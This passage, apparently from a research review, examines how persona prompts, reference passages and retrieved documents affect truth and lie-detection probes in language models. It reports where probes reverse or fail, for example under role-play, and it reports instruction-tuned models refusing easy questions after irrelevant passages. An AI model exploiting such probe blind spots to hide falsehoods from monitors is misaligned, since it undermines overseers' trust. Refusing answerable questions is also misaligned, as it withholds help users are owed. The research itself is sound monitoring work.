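| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.819 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.991 | 0.328 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.986 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with forced wrong answers | 0.978 | 0.976 |

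The "Did you lie?" probe reads the hidden state at the model's reply to that question. It separated true from false answers almost perfectly without the persona prompt, but ranked them in reverse with it. A conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real might well admit to lying, so a probe that reads the character's reply would rank the answers backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row, partly on questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" with an instruction to always answer "No". The training data includes both answers, labelled by whether they are factually correct. The correct answer, "Yes", disobeys the instruction, so the model is less likely to give it. Under persona prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. A similar probe trained without these questions scored 0.668 and 0.215.

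The new probe was worst at fictional characters. On Llama, it scored 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.894 for a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, while most other characters scored above 0.97. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model's training text describes these worlds so extensively that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world. This result is compatible with the weak effect of fiction that Lampinen and colleagues found, because there the model told a science-fiction story, whereas a persona prompt makes the model speak as someone who lives in the story.

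### Obedience, likelihood and a character's beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues then tested whether the older probes had learned something that usually accompanies truth. In one test, the instruction required an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appeared as "(13)", which broke the rule, and a wrong answer appeared as "[11]", which followed it. On Llama, the probe trained on statements in chat format scored 0.105, meaning it nearly always ranked the wrong answer in square brackets above the correct one. The probe with forced wrong answers in its training data scored 1.000.

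Another test uses earlier rounds of a game that rewards false answers, so that a false answer becomes more likely than the true one in the next round. A third test describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree. Several older probes did well on one or both of these tests. On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the game test and 0.993 on the character test.

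These tests show that obedience can strongly influence a truth probe, but they don't fully explain the failures under persona prompts. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under persona prompts. On Llama, the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.032 on the brackets test but 0.901 under persona prompts. Some other factor, which may differ between probes, must also affect the rankings.

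### Historical characters and false beliefs of their time

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found a much smaller effect of persona prompts. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic people from similar periods. They compared false statements that people of the character's time would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with false statements that those people would have rejected.

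The prompts clearly changed what the model said, and the model identified itself as the character in every test. A frozen truth probe at layer 56 also gave the period's false beliefs an advantage over other false statements. Relative to the scores without a persona, this advantage was 0.86 points on the probe's raw scale, and it appeared for all 15 characters. But the false beliefs still scored close to the other false statements and outside the range of true ones. In Qwen 3 8B, the advantage appeared for only 9 of the 15 characters.

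Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the prompt lowered the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected. They found no significant drop relative to truths the character would have accepted. This result deserves less weight than the main one because it comes from layer 30 of Llama. The probe was trained on plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance on statements in chat format, but at layer 56 its AUROC in that format was 0.92.

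Several differences between the studies could explain why Lampinen and colleagues found full reversals and Sturgeon and colleagues did not. The margin score compares a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, while the main comparison for historical characters is between two kinds of false statement. The conversations also contain earlier false claims attributed to the model, which a persona prompt does not. The historical statements appear in the user's message rather than the model's answer, but this seems less important because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results after moving the statements into the model's turn.

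### Roles, expected answers and re-evaluated facts

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as an explanation. On this account, the conversation suggests a role for the model, and its hidden states change to suit that role. This fits the swings during the argument between two copies of the model, the partial recovery when the model becomes a critic, and the weak effect of stories. It also explains why replayed and live conversations have similar effects, since both give the model the same role.

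Role-play doesn't settle whether the truth direction tracks truth or the expected answer, because a role also changes which answers to expect. A direction that tracks the expected answer would reverse for questions about chakras and stay the same for questions about sound in space, as Lampinen and colleagues observed. Their retraining makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The probe was retrained to handle only one kind of reversal, opposite day, which was marked by one recognizable exchange in the prompt. It could have learned to correct for opposite day while still tracking the expected answer everywhere else.

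An experiment by Ying and colleagues suggests that ordinary truth directions mix factual truth with what the user expects. They placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and labelled the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods. With these labels, a probe that tracked the facts would score close to 0, and one that tracked expectations would score close to 1. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. A probe trained on all the experiment's conditions together also did well on this one, so the hidden states contain enough information for a probe to track expectations too, if it is trained on labels that match them.

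The model could also be re-evaluating the fact itself. Its parameters don't change during a conversation, but processing the question in a new context could lead to a different judgment of what is true. The rapid swings in the two-sided argument are evidence against a lasting change of this kind, and so are the results for persona prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, the model whose truth direction reversed in conversations, the probe trained with forced wrong answers still ranked correct answers above the character's false ones 90% of the time. At least with a short persona prompt, the hidden states still distinguish what the model would say as an ordinary assistant from what it says in character.

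Re-evaluation remains more plausible for the conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, on questions that the models answered correctly and consistently as an assistant. Gemma's answers about consciousness and chakras were less secure, and a long conversation may change its judgment on such questions more easily than a one-line prompt changes its judgment on the shape of the Earth. Applying von Klinski and colleagues' probe to Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would help test whether re-evaluation occurred. If the probe still ranked the correct answers higher, the original reversal would mostly reflect the expected answer. If the probe's ranking also reversed, re-evaluation would become more likely, although the probe could also have failed because long conversations differ so much from its training data.

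## Reference text beside a single statement

Unlike a persona prompt that encourages false answers, a reference passage should help a model answer correctly, though the passage may be wrong or irrelevant to the question. Duan and colleagues' 2024 test with Wikipedia passages did not include wrong or irrelevant ones, and its score compared each answer only with the question. *How Context Shapes Truth*, a 2026 paper by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compares the hidden states for true and false answers about the same statement, with and without a passage. Adding a passage changed the direction of the vector between the two states and often lengthened it. However, every prompt also told the model which answer to give, and neither the vector's direction nor its length can distinguish the effect of truth from that of the instruction.

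Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, provide better evidence about truth. They trained probes on labelled statements, then tested how the probes' output changed when a statement came after a sentence that supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting and contradicting sentences mostly moved the output in the right direction, but irrelevant sentences often changed it too.

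### Four prompts for each statement

Adarsh and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. One of their statements is "Lough Foyle is a territory of United Kingdom", about an inlet that Ireland and the United Kingdom both claim. The prompt lists "Yes" and "No" as options A and B, in random order, and names the option that the model must choose and justify. Each statement appears in four prompts, because each of the two required answers is tested with and without a passage.

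The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model's next token is always a closing parenthesis, so the states can't differ just because the next word does. The dataset's label determines which of the two answers is true. The truth vector v is the hidden state before the true answer minus the hidden state before the false one. If v₀ is this vector without a passage and v₁ is the vector with one, then:

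angle = arccos[v₀·v₁ / (|v₀||v₁|)]

relative magnitude = |v₁|² / |v₀|²

An angle of 0° means the passage leaves the direction unchanged, 90° means the new direction has no component along the original, and 180° means the passage reverses the direction. A relative magnitude above 1 means the passage moves the two states further apart. The paper describes this measure as a ratio of distances, but the formula squares the distances, so a value of 1.34 corresponds to a distance only about 16% longer.

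Adarsh and colleagues calculate both measures for each statement and then average each measure across statements. The average ratio can exceed 1 even without a general increase in squared distance. If a passage doubled the squared distance for half the statements and halved it for the others, the average ratio would be 1.25.

The eight datasets contain 500 to 1,736 statements each. Three come from fact-checks about territorial disputes, politics and science, and one pairs claims about films with plot synopses. Two concern whether a bill is relevant to a company. Each statement in these two includes either the bill or a description of the company, and the passage supplies the other. The last two use the same statements from the ConflictQA benchmark, once with passages that agree with stored knowledge and once with passages that contradict it. GPT-4 generated this material, and Adarsh and colleagues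 acknowledge that the smaller models they tested may lack the stored knowledge it relies on.

### Direction and distance

The angle follows a similar pattern in all four models. It starts near 90° in the early layers, falls sharply in the middle ones, and then levels off or rises again. In Llama and Mistral, the angle begins to fall around layer 9 and reaches its minimum near layer 15. In Qwen and SmolLM, it begins to fall around layers 14 to 16 and reaches its minimum at layers 20 to 25. The later rise appears in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, for political fact-checks and for passages that contradict stored knowledge.

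Adarsh and colleagues suggest that truth has little meaning in the early layers, which mainly process syntax. But an average angle of 90° could also come from equal numbers of 0° and 180° angles. This could happen if early layers mainly reflect the letter of the selected option, and "Yes" is option A in one prompt and option B in the other.

The relative magnitude varies in early layers, usually peaks above 1 in the middle layers, and then declines. In the final layer, it ranges from 0.85 to 1.34. Asterisks mark values significantly above 1.

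| Statements | Llama 8B | Mistral 12B | Qwen 4B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial disputes | 1.18* | 1.08* | 1.13* | 1.11* |
| Politics | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.07* | 1.15* |
| Science | 1.10* | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.19* |
| Films | 1.13* | 1.00 | 1.06* | 0.96 |
| Lobbying, passage gives the bill | 1.06* | 1.06* | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Lobbying, passage describes the company | 1.15* | 1.18* | 1.06* | 1.00 |
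| ConflictQA, contradicting passage | 1.20* | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.26* |
| ConflictQA, agreeing passage | 1.34* | 1.02 | 1.06* | 1.16* |

The increase is significant in 20 of the 32 cases, including seven of eight for Llama but only three of eight for Mistral. The asterisks mark only increases, so the table doesn't show whether Mistral's values of 0.85 and 0.87 are reliable decreases.

The largest value, 1.34, also comes from a heavily filtered set of statements. Adarsh and colleagues kept a statement only if the model followed the instruction in all four prompts. On ConflictQA, Llama followed the instruction 69% of the time without a passage but only 41% with an agreeing one, so at most 41% of the statements contribute to the 1.34. Llama argued against the passage on these statements when instructed to, and the passage may have affected the others differently.

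As further evidence that passages increase separation, the paper compares a true answer given with a passage to a false answer given without one, and vice versa. For Llama on the film statements, these comparisons give relative magnitudes of 1.89 and 1.87, against 1.13 when both answers have the passage. The two answers in each mixed comparison follow different prompts, as with Duan and colleagues' confidence prompts, so 1.13 is the fairer value.

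### Relevant and random text

Adarsh and colleagues tested whether the content of the passage matters by replacing it with five kinds of unrelated text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other statements in the same dataset. The first four had the same number of words as the original passage. Testing each replacement on eight datasets gave 40 comparisons per model, all in the final layer.

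| Model | Angle significantly larger with the relevant passage | Relative magnitude significantly larger with the relevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 24 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Mistral 12B | 27 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Qwen 4B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolLM 3B | 7 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Adarsh and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish relevant from irrelevant text mainly through direction, and smaller models through magnitude. They suggest this is because smaller models have too few dimensions to represent different passages as different directions. The counts support the conclusion about smaller models, but the larger models show differences in magnitude about as often as in direction. The study also covers only four models, each from a different family, so it isn't clear that size is the cause.

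Llama's results also show that a larger distance doesn't require a relevant passage. On territorial disputes, its relative magnitude was 1.18 with the right passage and 0.19 higher, or about 1.37, with a passage belonging to another statement. But on the ConflictQA statements, random characters lowered the relative magnitude to about 0.74, while an agreeing passage raised it to 1.34.

Passages that contradict stored knowledge changed the direction of the truth vector most clearly. In the final layer, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did in Llama, and 12 to 17 degrees more in Mistral. In Llama, passages that agree with stored knowledge often turned it less than random text did. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge and the passage reinforce each other when they agree and compete in the later layers when they don't.

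According to the abstract, conflicting passages produce larger geometric changes, but this holds more clearly for the angle than for the distance. In three of the four models, the final-layer relative magnitude was higher with the agreeing passage than with the conflicting one.

The angle would also differ between agreeing and contradicting passages if the hidden state reflected whether the instructed answer matches the passage. The true answer matches an agreeing passage, while the false answer matches a contradicting one, so a contradicting passage could turn the vector away from its original direction without changing how the model represents facts.

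### Truth or the instructed answer

Neither measure depends on which answer is labelled true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both v₀ and v₁, which leaves the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues would therefore have obtained the same averages if they had assigned the labels at random for each statement.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that an instruction to answer "Yes" adds a vector s to the hidden state and an instruction to answer "No" subtracts it. Suppose also that a true answer adds a vector t and a false answer subtracts it. The truth vector is then:

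v = 2t + 2s for a true statement

v = 2t − 2s for a false statement

Each vector therefore combines truth with the instructed answer, and the angle and relative magnitude cannot separate the two. For example, let s be 3 units long and t half a unit long, at right angles to each other. If a passage doubles t and leaves s unchanged, the relative magnitude rises only to (9 + 1) / (9 + 0.25) = 1.08. If it instead lengthens s to 3.5 and leaves t unchanged, truth is no more prominent than before, but the relative magnitude rises to (12.25 + 0.25) / 9.25 = 1.35, more than any value in the table.

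One solution is to average v over equal numbers of true and false statements before calculating its direction and length. The instructed answer then cancels out, leaving 2t. This average is the difference between class means, so researchers could calculate it from the same hidden states.

The probes in the paper's appendix offer some evidence about truth, because their accuracy depends on the labels. If half the statements in a dataset are true, a probe that detected only the instructed answer would be right half the time. If 80% were false, it could reach 80% accuracy by treating every "No" answer as true. Accuracy is therefore evidence of a truth signal only if it exceeds the share of the more common label.

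Adarsh and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was usually low in the early layers and often peaked in the middle ones. Logistic regression and another linear classifier did best, while the difference of averages was reasonably accurate. The researchers take these results as validation of their truth vectors. The results suggest that the middle layers contain information about truth, but a probe can find this information even where the instructed answer dominates the angle and relative magnitude. In their discussion, the researchers also don't compare the probes' accuracy with and without a passage, which would help show whether the passage makes truth easier to detect.

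Even if a longer distance between the classes came entirely from truth, they wouldn't necessarily be easier to separate, because classes can move apart while overlapping more. The angle and relative magnitude also don't reliably predict the model's output. Changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False" correlated only weakly with the angle. Their correlation with relative magnitude reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers on some datasets but was inconsistent across datasets.

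In a final test, Adarsh and colleagues added the difference of averages to the hidden states, or subtracted it, to see whether the model would switch its answer. With the best layer and strength, nearly all answers switched in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, while the rate in Qwen ranged from 11% to 100% depending on the dataset and whether there was a passage. The vector can affect the output, but it could do so by overriding the instruction to say "Yes" or "No". The evidence for a truth direction would be stronger if the same change turned "No" into "Yes" for true statements and "Yes" into "No" for false ones, but the paper doesn't report these switches separately.

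Because the labels drop out, calculating the angle doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Adarsh and colleagues propose using the angle to flag passages that conflict with a model's stored knowledge. But each check would require four prompts with prescribed answers, and a large angle wouldn't show whether the passage or the stored knowledge was wrong.

### Supporting, contradicting and irrelevant sentences

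Schouten and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B and 13B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B. Each prompt contains one or more premises, which are sentences labeled "correct" or "incorrect", followed by a final sentence, the hypothesis. For instance, the premise may be that December is in winter in New York, and the hypothesis that New York's shortest period of daylight is in December.

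The statements come from two datasets. EntailmentBank contains school science questions, which a model may be able to answer from stored knowledge. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". With SNLI, the model has to rely on the premise, although the wording of the hypotheses gives some clues to the right label.

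The researchers read the hidden state at the full stop after the hypothesis. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed premises called "correct". The table shows the average probability of truth that logistic regression probes, each at its most accurate layer, gave to hypotheses in Llama 2 7B.

| Relation to the hypothesis, and label of the premise | EntailmentBank, trained without premises | EntailmentBank, trained with premises | SNLI, trained without premises | SNLI, trained with premises |
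|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it, "correct" | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Supports it, "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicts it, "incorrect" | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Contradicts it, "correct" | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Even the probes trained without premises gave a higher probability to supported hypotheses than to contradicted ones. A direction learned from isolated statements is therefore also affected by text placed before a statement. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premise, as a probe that measured only the model's prior belief would be.

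The probes trained with premises responded more strongly, but they may have learned to detect agreement between the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, the label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so a probe could succeed this way. The same is possible in EntailmentBank, where the supported answers are also the correct ones, so the model may already have favoured them without any premise. The value of 0.50 for no premise averages over correct and wrong answers, so the rise to 0.78 or 0.92 overstates the premise's effect.

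### Correct updating and consistency errors

Whether a change in the probe's output is correct depends on how the model should treat the premise. Schouten and colleagues distinguish three kinds of belief. A prior belief doesn't depend on the premise. A conditional belief is based on the premise as the prompt presents it, so calling a supporting premise "incorrect" shouldn't make the hypothesis more likely than having no premise. A marginal belief is based on the model's own judgment of the premise, so it makes no difference whether the prompt calls the premise "correct" or "incorrect".

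They measure departures from the last two with error scores. Let p be the probe's output without a premise, p₊ its output after a premise called "correct", and p₋ its output after the same premise called "incorrect". Then:

E3 = max[(p₋ − p) / (p₊ − p), 0]

E4 = |p₋ − p₊| / |p₊ − p|

E3 is zero for a consistent conditional belief and E4 is zero for a consistent marginal one. If p = 0.5, p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.6, then E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67, so the probe falls between the conditional and marginal cases. If p₋ is 0.4 instead, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1.33, as we would expect if the model accepts the label as correct.

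In Llama 2 7B, the EntailmentBank probe trained with premises had an E3 of 0.08 and an E4 of 1.16, close to a conditional belief. On SNLI, the corresponding scores were 0.63 and 0.42, so the probe matched neither kind of belief well. The SNLI probe trained without premises made a clearer error by rating supported hypotheses as more likely after a premise called "incorrect" (0.75) than after the same premise called "correct" (0.67). This ordering is wrong whether the premise is taken at face value or judged independently.

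Irrelevant text provides a simpler test because it shouldn't change the output under any of these interpretations. Schouten and colleagues tested premises irrelevant to the hypothesis and premises with randomly replaced letters. They calculated the error by dividing the size of the change each one caused by the size of the change the relevant premise caused, so an error of 1 means the two effects were equally large.

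| EntailmentBank, logistic regression probe | Error with scrambled premise | Error with unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained without premises | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained with premises | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Training the probe with premises reduced the errors considerably, but irrelevant text still had about half the effect of a real premise. The larger 13B model did worse when the probe was trained without premises. Part of this may come from dividing by the average effect of real premises, which was also smaller for that probe in the 13B model.

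These scores count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether irrelevant sentences consistently made a hypothesis look more true or more false. A consistent shift would fit the explanation by Ravfogel and colleagues that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true ones. A model that had learned this pattern might treat an unrelated false sentence as a sign that the next one is false. That could help it predict ordinary text, but it would still be a mistake when judging the hypothesis.

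How far a relevant passage should change a reader's belief also depends on how certain the reader already was and how reliable the source is. Suppose a passage is nine times as likely to contradict a statement when the statement is false as when it is true. By Bayes' rule, a contradicting passage should lower a reader's probability for the statement from 50% to 10%, but from 99% to only about 92%. A large change is reasonable for a description of an unseen picture but may be a mistake for a well-known fact.

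Whether a probe should follow the reference text also depends on the probe's purpose. If a passage wrongly says that December is a summer month in New York, a probe that follows the passage can identify which answers agree with it, but would mislead anyone trying to detect fabricated answers about the real world. Instruction tuning may make probes more likely to follow the text. In the later layers of OLMo, probes on the instruction-tuned version depended more on whether the prompt called a premise "correct" or "incorrect" than probes on the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

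### Changing the premise inside the model

A model could use the truth direction to work out whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, or the direction could only reflect the result. To find out, Schouten and colleagues left the text unchanged and moved the premise's hidden states in Llama 2 13B towards "false" along the truth direction. They did this in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then used the same direction to read the truth of the hypothesis.

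Hypotheses that the premise supports became less likely, and those it contradicts became more likely. These opposite effects suggest that the model uses information along this direction when it relates the two sentences, because simply copying the shift from the premise to the hypothesis would have made both kinds less likely.

The largest average change was about ten percentage points, but changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by 28 points, according to a difference-of-averages probe trained with premises. So the direction seems to carry only part of the premise's effect. Moving the hidden states along the logistic regression direction had less effect than moving them along the difference-of-averages direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, although logistic regression classified the statements more accurately.

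## Retrieved documents in question answering

Researchers chose the reference text in the experiments on single statements, but in practice a search program often chooses it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program finds documents that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. The model can then use facts that are missing from its stored knowledge, but the search may also return irrelevant or inaccurate documents.

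Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, measured how far documents move the hidden state just before the model answers. Relevant documents moved it little, while random ones moved it a long way. Duan and colleagues measured a different quantity, the gap between correct and fabricated answers, and found that a helpful passage widened it in base models, so the two results need not conflict. Other studies use hidden states to detect answers that are wrong or that the documents don't support.

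### Relevant, distracting and random documents

Yeh and Li tested the instruction-tuned models Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA ask for facts, while StrategyQA asks yes/no questions that require several reasoning steps. They classed a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without documents, and as hard otherwise. For Gemma, 150 of the TriviaQA questions were easy and 50 were hard.

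The researchers then added one passage of about 256 words to the question. One question asks who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. They used three kinds of passage:

- Relevant: contains the answer or facts that support it, such as a passage about Jimi Hendrix burning his guitar there.
- Distracting: resembles the question but doesn't help, such as a passage that mentions the festival and the year but not Hendrix.
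- Random: comes from the search results for another question, such as a passage about the casting of old films.

A linear classifier trained on the final-layer hidden state at the prompt's last token could distinguish prompts with a passage from prompts without one. With random passages, it was at least 97% accurate, and the states lay 0.44 to 0.78 from its decision boundary on average. With relevant passages, accuracy was also high, but the average distance was only 0.24 to 0.53, which suggests that relevant passages changed the hidden state clearly but less than random ones did.

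These distances are relative. Yeh and Li reduced the states to 16 dimensions and scaled each state to length 1. If they centred the states first, as is usual, the distances measure the size of the shift relative to other differences between prompts.

By definition, the models answered none of the hard questions correctly without documents. With a relevant passage, Gemma answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly, and accuracy across all models and datasets ranged from 35% to 81%. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mainly confirm what a model already knows and often don't influence its hidden states enough on hard questions. But the accuracy figures suggest that a passage can supply a missing answer without changing the last hidden state much.

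### Refusals after unhelpful documents

The instruction-tuned models often refused to answer when the passage didn't help, even if they had answered the same question correctly without it, while the base models rarely refused.

| Gemma 3 27B, easy TriviaQA questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, relevant passage | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Base, distracting passage | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
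| Base, random passage | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, relevant passage | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, distracting passage | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, random passage | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

The effect was weaker in Llama 4 Scout, which refused 58.8% of easy TriviaQA questions after a random passage, compared with 1.0% for its base version. Random passages also shifted hidden states much less in the base models than in the instruction-tuned ones. Among the instruction-tuned models, refusals were more common when the hidden state had moved further from where it was without a passage.

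Yeh and Li infer that models recognise uninformative text and switch to refusing. A simpler explanation is that the shift in internal signals reflects the upcoming refusal, which starts with a different word than an answer giving a name or date would. A similar problem arose with evaluation instructions, where a probe might detect the upcoming "Yes" or "No".

The refusals also don't show that the model has lost access to its stored knowledge. It may treat the prompt as a request to answer from the document, in which case refusing is reasonable.

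### Several documents and later layers

Because search systems usually return several documents, Yeh and Li combined one relevant passage with three distracting or three random ones, in random order. The hidden states stayed close to those for the relevant passage alone. On the three factual datasets, a classifier distinguished prompts with added distracting passages from prompts with only the relevant one with 46% to 74% accuracy (chance is about 50%). On StrategyQA, however, its accuracy was 98% for Gemma and 93% for Llama.

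Accuracy was less stable than the hidden states. Gemma's accuracy on easy TriviaQA questions fell from 90.4% to 82.6% with distracting passages and to 87.7% with random ones. Losses were sometimes much larger on hard questions, as when Qwen's accuracy on PopQA fell from 81.0% to 57.1% with distracting passages. One relevant document therefore prevents most refusals, but distracting documents can still cause errors.

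In Llama 4 Scout, the internal states for different kinds of passage separate at different layers. On TriviaQA, the states for relevant, distracting and random passages overlapped at layer 12. By layer 23, random passages formed a separate group. Relevant and distracting passages began to separate only at about layer 35, and never did so completely. The states for prompts without a passage started far from all the others, but those for relevant passages moved towards them in later layers. By layer 46, the two groups were close.

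Yeh and Li take this as a sign that later layers rely more on stored knowledge than on the document. But the last layers also prepare the next word, so two prompts that lead to the same answer should end in similar states, whether the answer came from the document or from stored knowledge. The early gap may partly reflect the presence of a document in the prompt, regardless of its content.

*CoRect* (2026) gives more direct evidence that later layers can override a correct answer. It passes the hidden state at each layer through the model's output step to find which word that state favours. In 154 failures, the correct answer appeared in the middle layers, but later layers favoured a different one. In another 128, the correct answer remained the favourite until the last layer. These cases show that an override can happen, but not that it explains why the states for relevant passages move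 closer to those without a passage.

### Why a small shift is compatible with a wider gap

Yeh and Li measured how far a document moves a single internal state, taken before the model answers. Duan and colleagues compared the states after a correct answer and after a fabricated one. *How Context Shapes Truth* also compared two states, but for prompts that prescribe opposite answers, and often found that adding a passage lengthened the vector between true and false.

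Invented states in two dimensions show how the two quantities can change independently.

| Document | Before the answer | After the true answer | After the false answer | Shift before the answer | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | – | 2 |
| Relevant | (0.1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 0.1 | 4 |
| Random | (5, 0) | (6, 1) | (6, −1) | 5 | 2 |

The relevant document barely moves the state before the answer but doubles the distance between the answers. The random document moves all three states by the same amount, which leaves the distance between the answers unchanged. Yeh and Li didn't compare true and false answers to the same question, so their results can't show whether documents make the two easier to separate.

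### Documents that conflict with stored knowledge

A relevant document can still contradict what the model learned in training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares a model's hidden states for statements that agree with its stored knowledge and statements that conflict with it. In a two-dimensional plot, the two kinds formed separate clusters, and irrelevant text made them less distinct.

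The difference generally grew in deeper layers and larger models, though unevenly. The researchers measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the divergence was 0.32 at layer 2, 0.23 at layer 8 and 0.66 at layer 32. At the deepest layer they measured in each model, the divergence rose from 0.34 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.70 in the one with 32 billion.

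They then trained a probe on facts from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs real facts with altered versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 97% accurate on new MQuAKE facts and 82% to 88% accurate on three question-answering benchmarks. The paper describes the two kinds of statement as linearly separable, but neither the plot nor the probe's accuracy establishes this, because the plotting method, t-SNE, is nonlinear and can exaggerate clusters, and the probe is a three-layer neural network.

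The probe may also be detecting falsehood. An altered fact usually conflicts with stored knowledge because it is false and the model has stored the true version. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need true statements that contradict what the model has stored. A probe that detects conflict should flag those statements, while one that detects actual falsehood should not.

This probe reads statements from the document, not the model's answer, and a conflict doesn't determine which side the answer will take. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes experiments that use contradictory documents to find out whether an answer came from the document or from memory, because they conflate the source of an answer with how the model resolves a conflict.

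### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer can be faithful to a document without being true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) calls a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, and true if established, verifiable knowledge supports it. If the retrieved document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is faithful but false, "Canberra" is true but unfaithful, and "Melbourne" is neither faithful nor true.

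According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), models almost always give the answer in a false document of this kind when a whole coherent paragraph supports it. A detector that checks only whether an answer is faithful to the document would accept these false answers.

The distinction also affects what counts as an improvement. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses its conflict probe to mark contradictory statements, then trains the model to pay more attention to them. On single-step questions with altered documents, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. The training made the model more faithful to the document, but also more likely to repeat a falsehood when the document contains one.

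### Detecting unsupported answers

The main benchmark for faithfulness is RAGTruth, a set of labelled responses that six models wrote from source documents. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on 15,090 of these responses and tested them on 2,700 others. The probes used hidden states from a separate "observer" model, not from the models that wrote the responses. The observer read the document, the question and the finished response, and the probes used the average of its middle-layer states over the response.

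Probes on four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same models directly whether the response contained unsupported content gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, but the researchers tried just one prompt, and only the probes had labelled training data.

Part of the probes' score could come from recognising the task. Unsupported content appears in 17.8% to 64.3% of responses, depending on whether the task is to answer questions, summarise text or describe structured data. The three tasks are equally common in the test set and the overall rate is 34.9%, so the third task's rate must be about 22.6%. A detector using only the task type would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.73. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores within each task, the best probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.859, still well above chance.

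The signal was much stronger in the response than before it. In a smaller test on 5,000 training responses, the state just before the response gave an AUROC of 0.52, one token near the end of the response gave 0.63 to 0.70, and the average over the response gave 0.73 to 0.80. A weak signal before the response is expected in this design, because the observer's state at that point is the same for a supported and an unsupported response to the same prompt. Even so, 0.52 is surprisingly low, since the prompt alone should reveal the task.

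These results show that the observer's hidden states contain information about whether the response fits the document. They can't show that the model writing the response has an internal signal that it is fabricating, because the probe doesn't use that model's hidden states. LettuceDetect, a specialised text classifier, reached 0.864 on the same responses, which suggests that a model trained to compare the texts directly can also get much of the information found in the observer's states.

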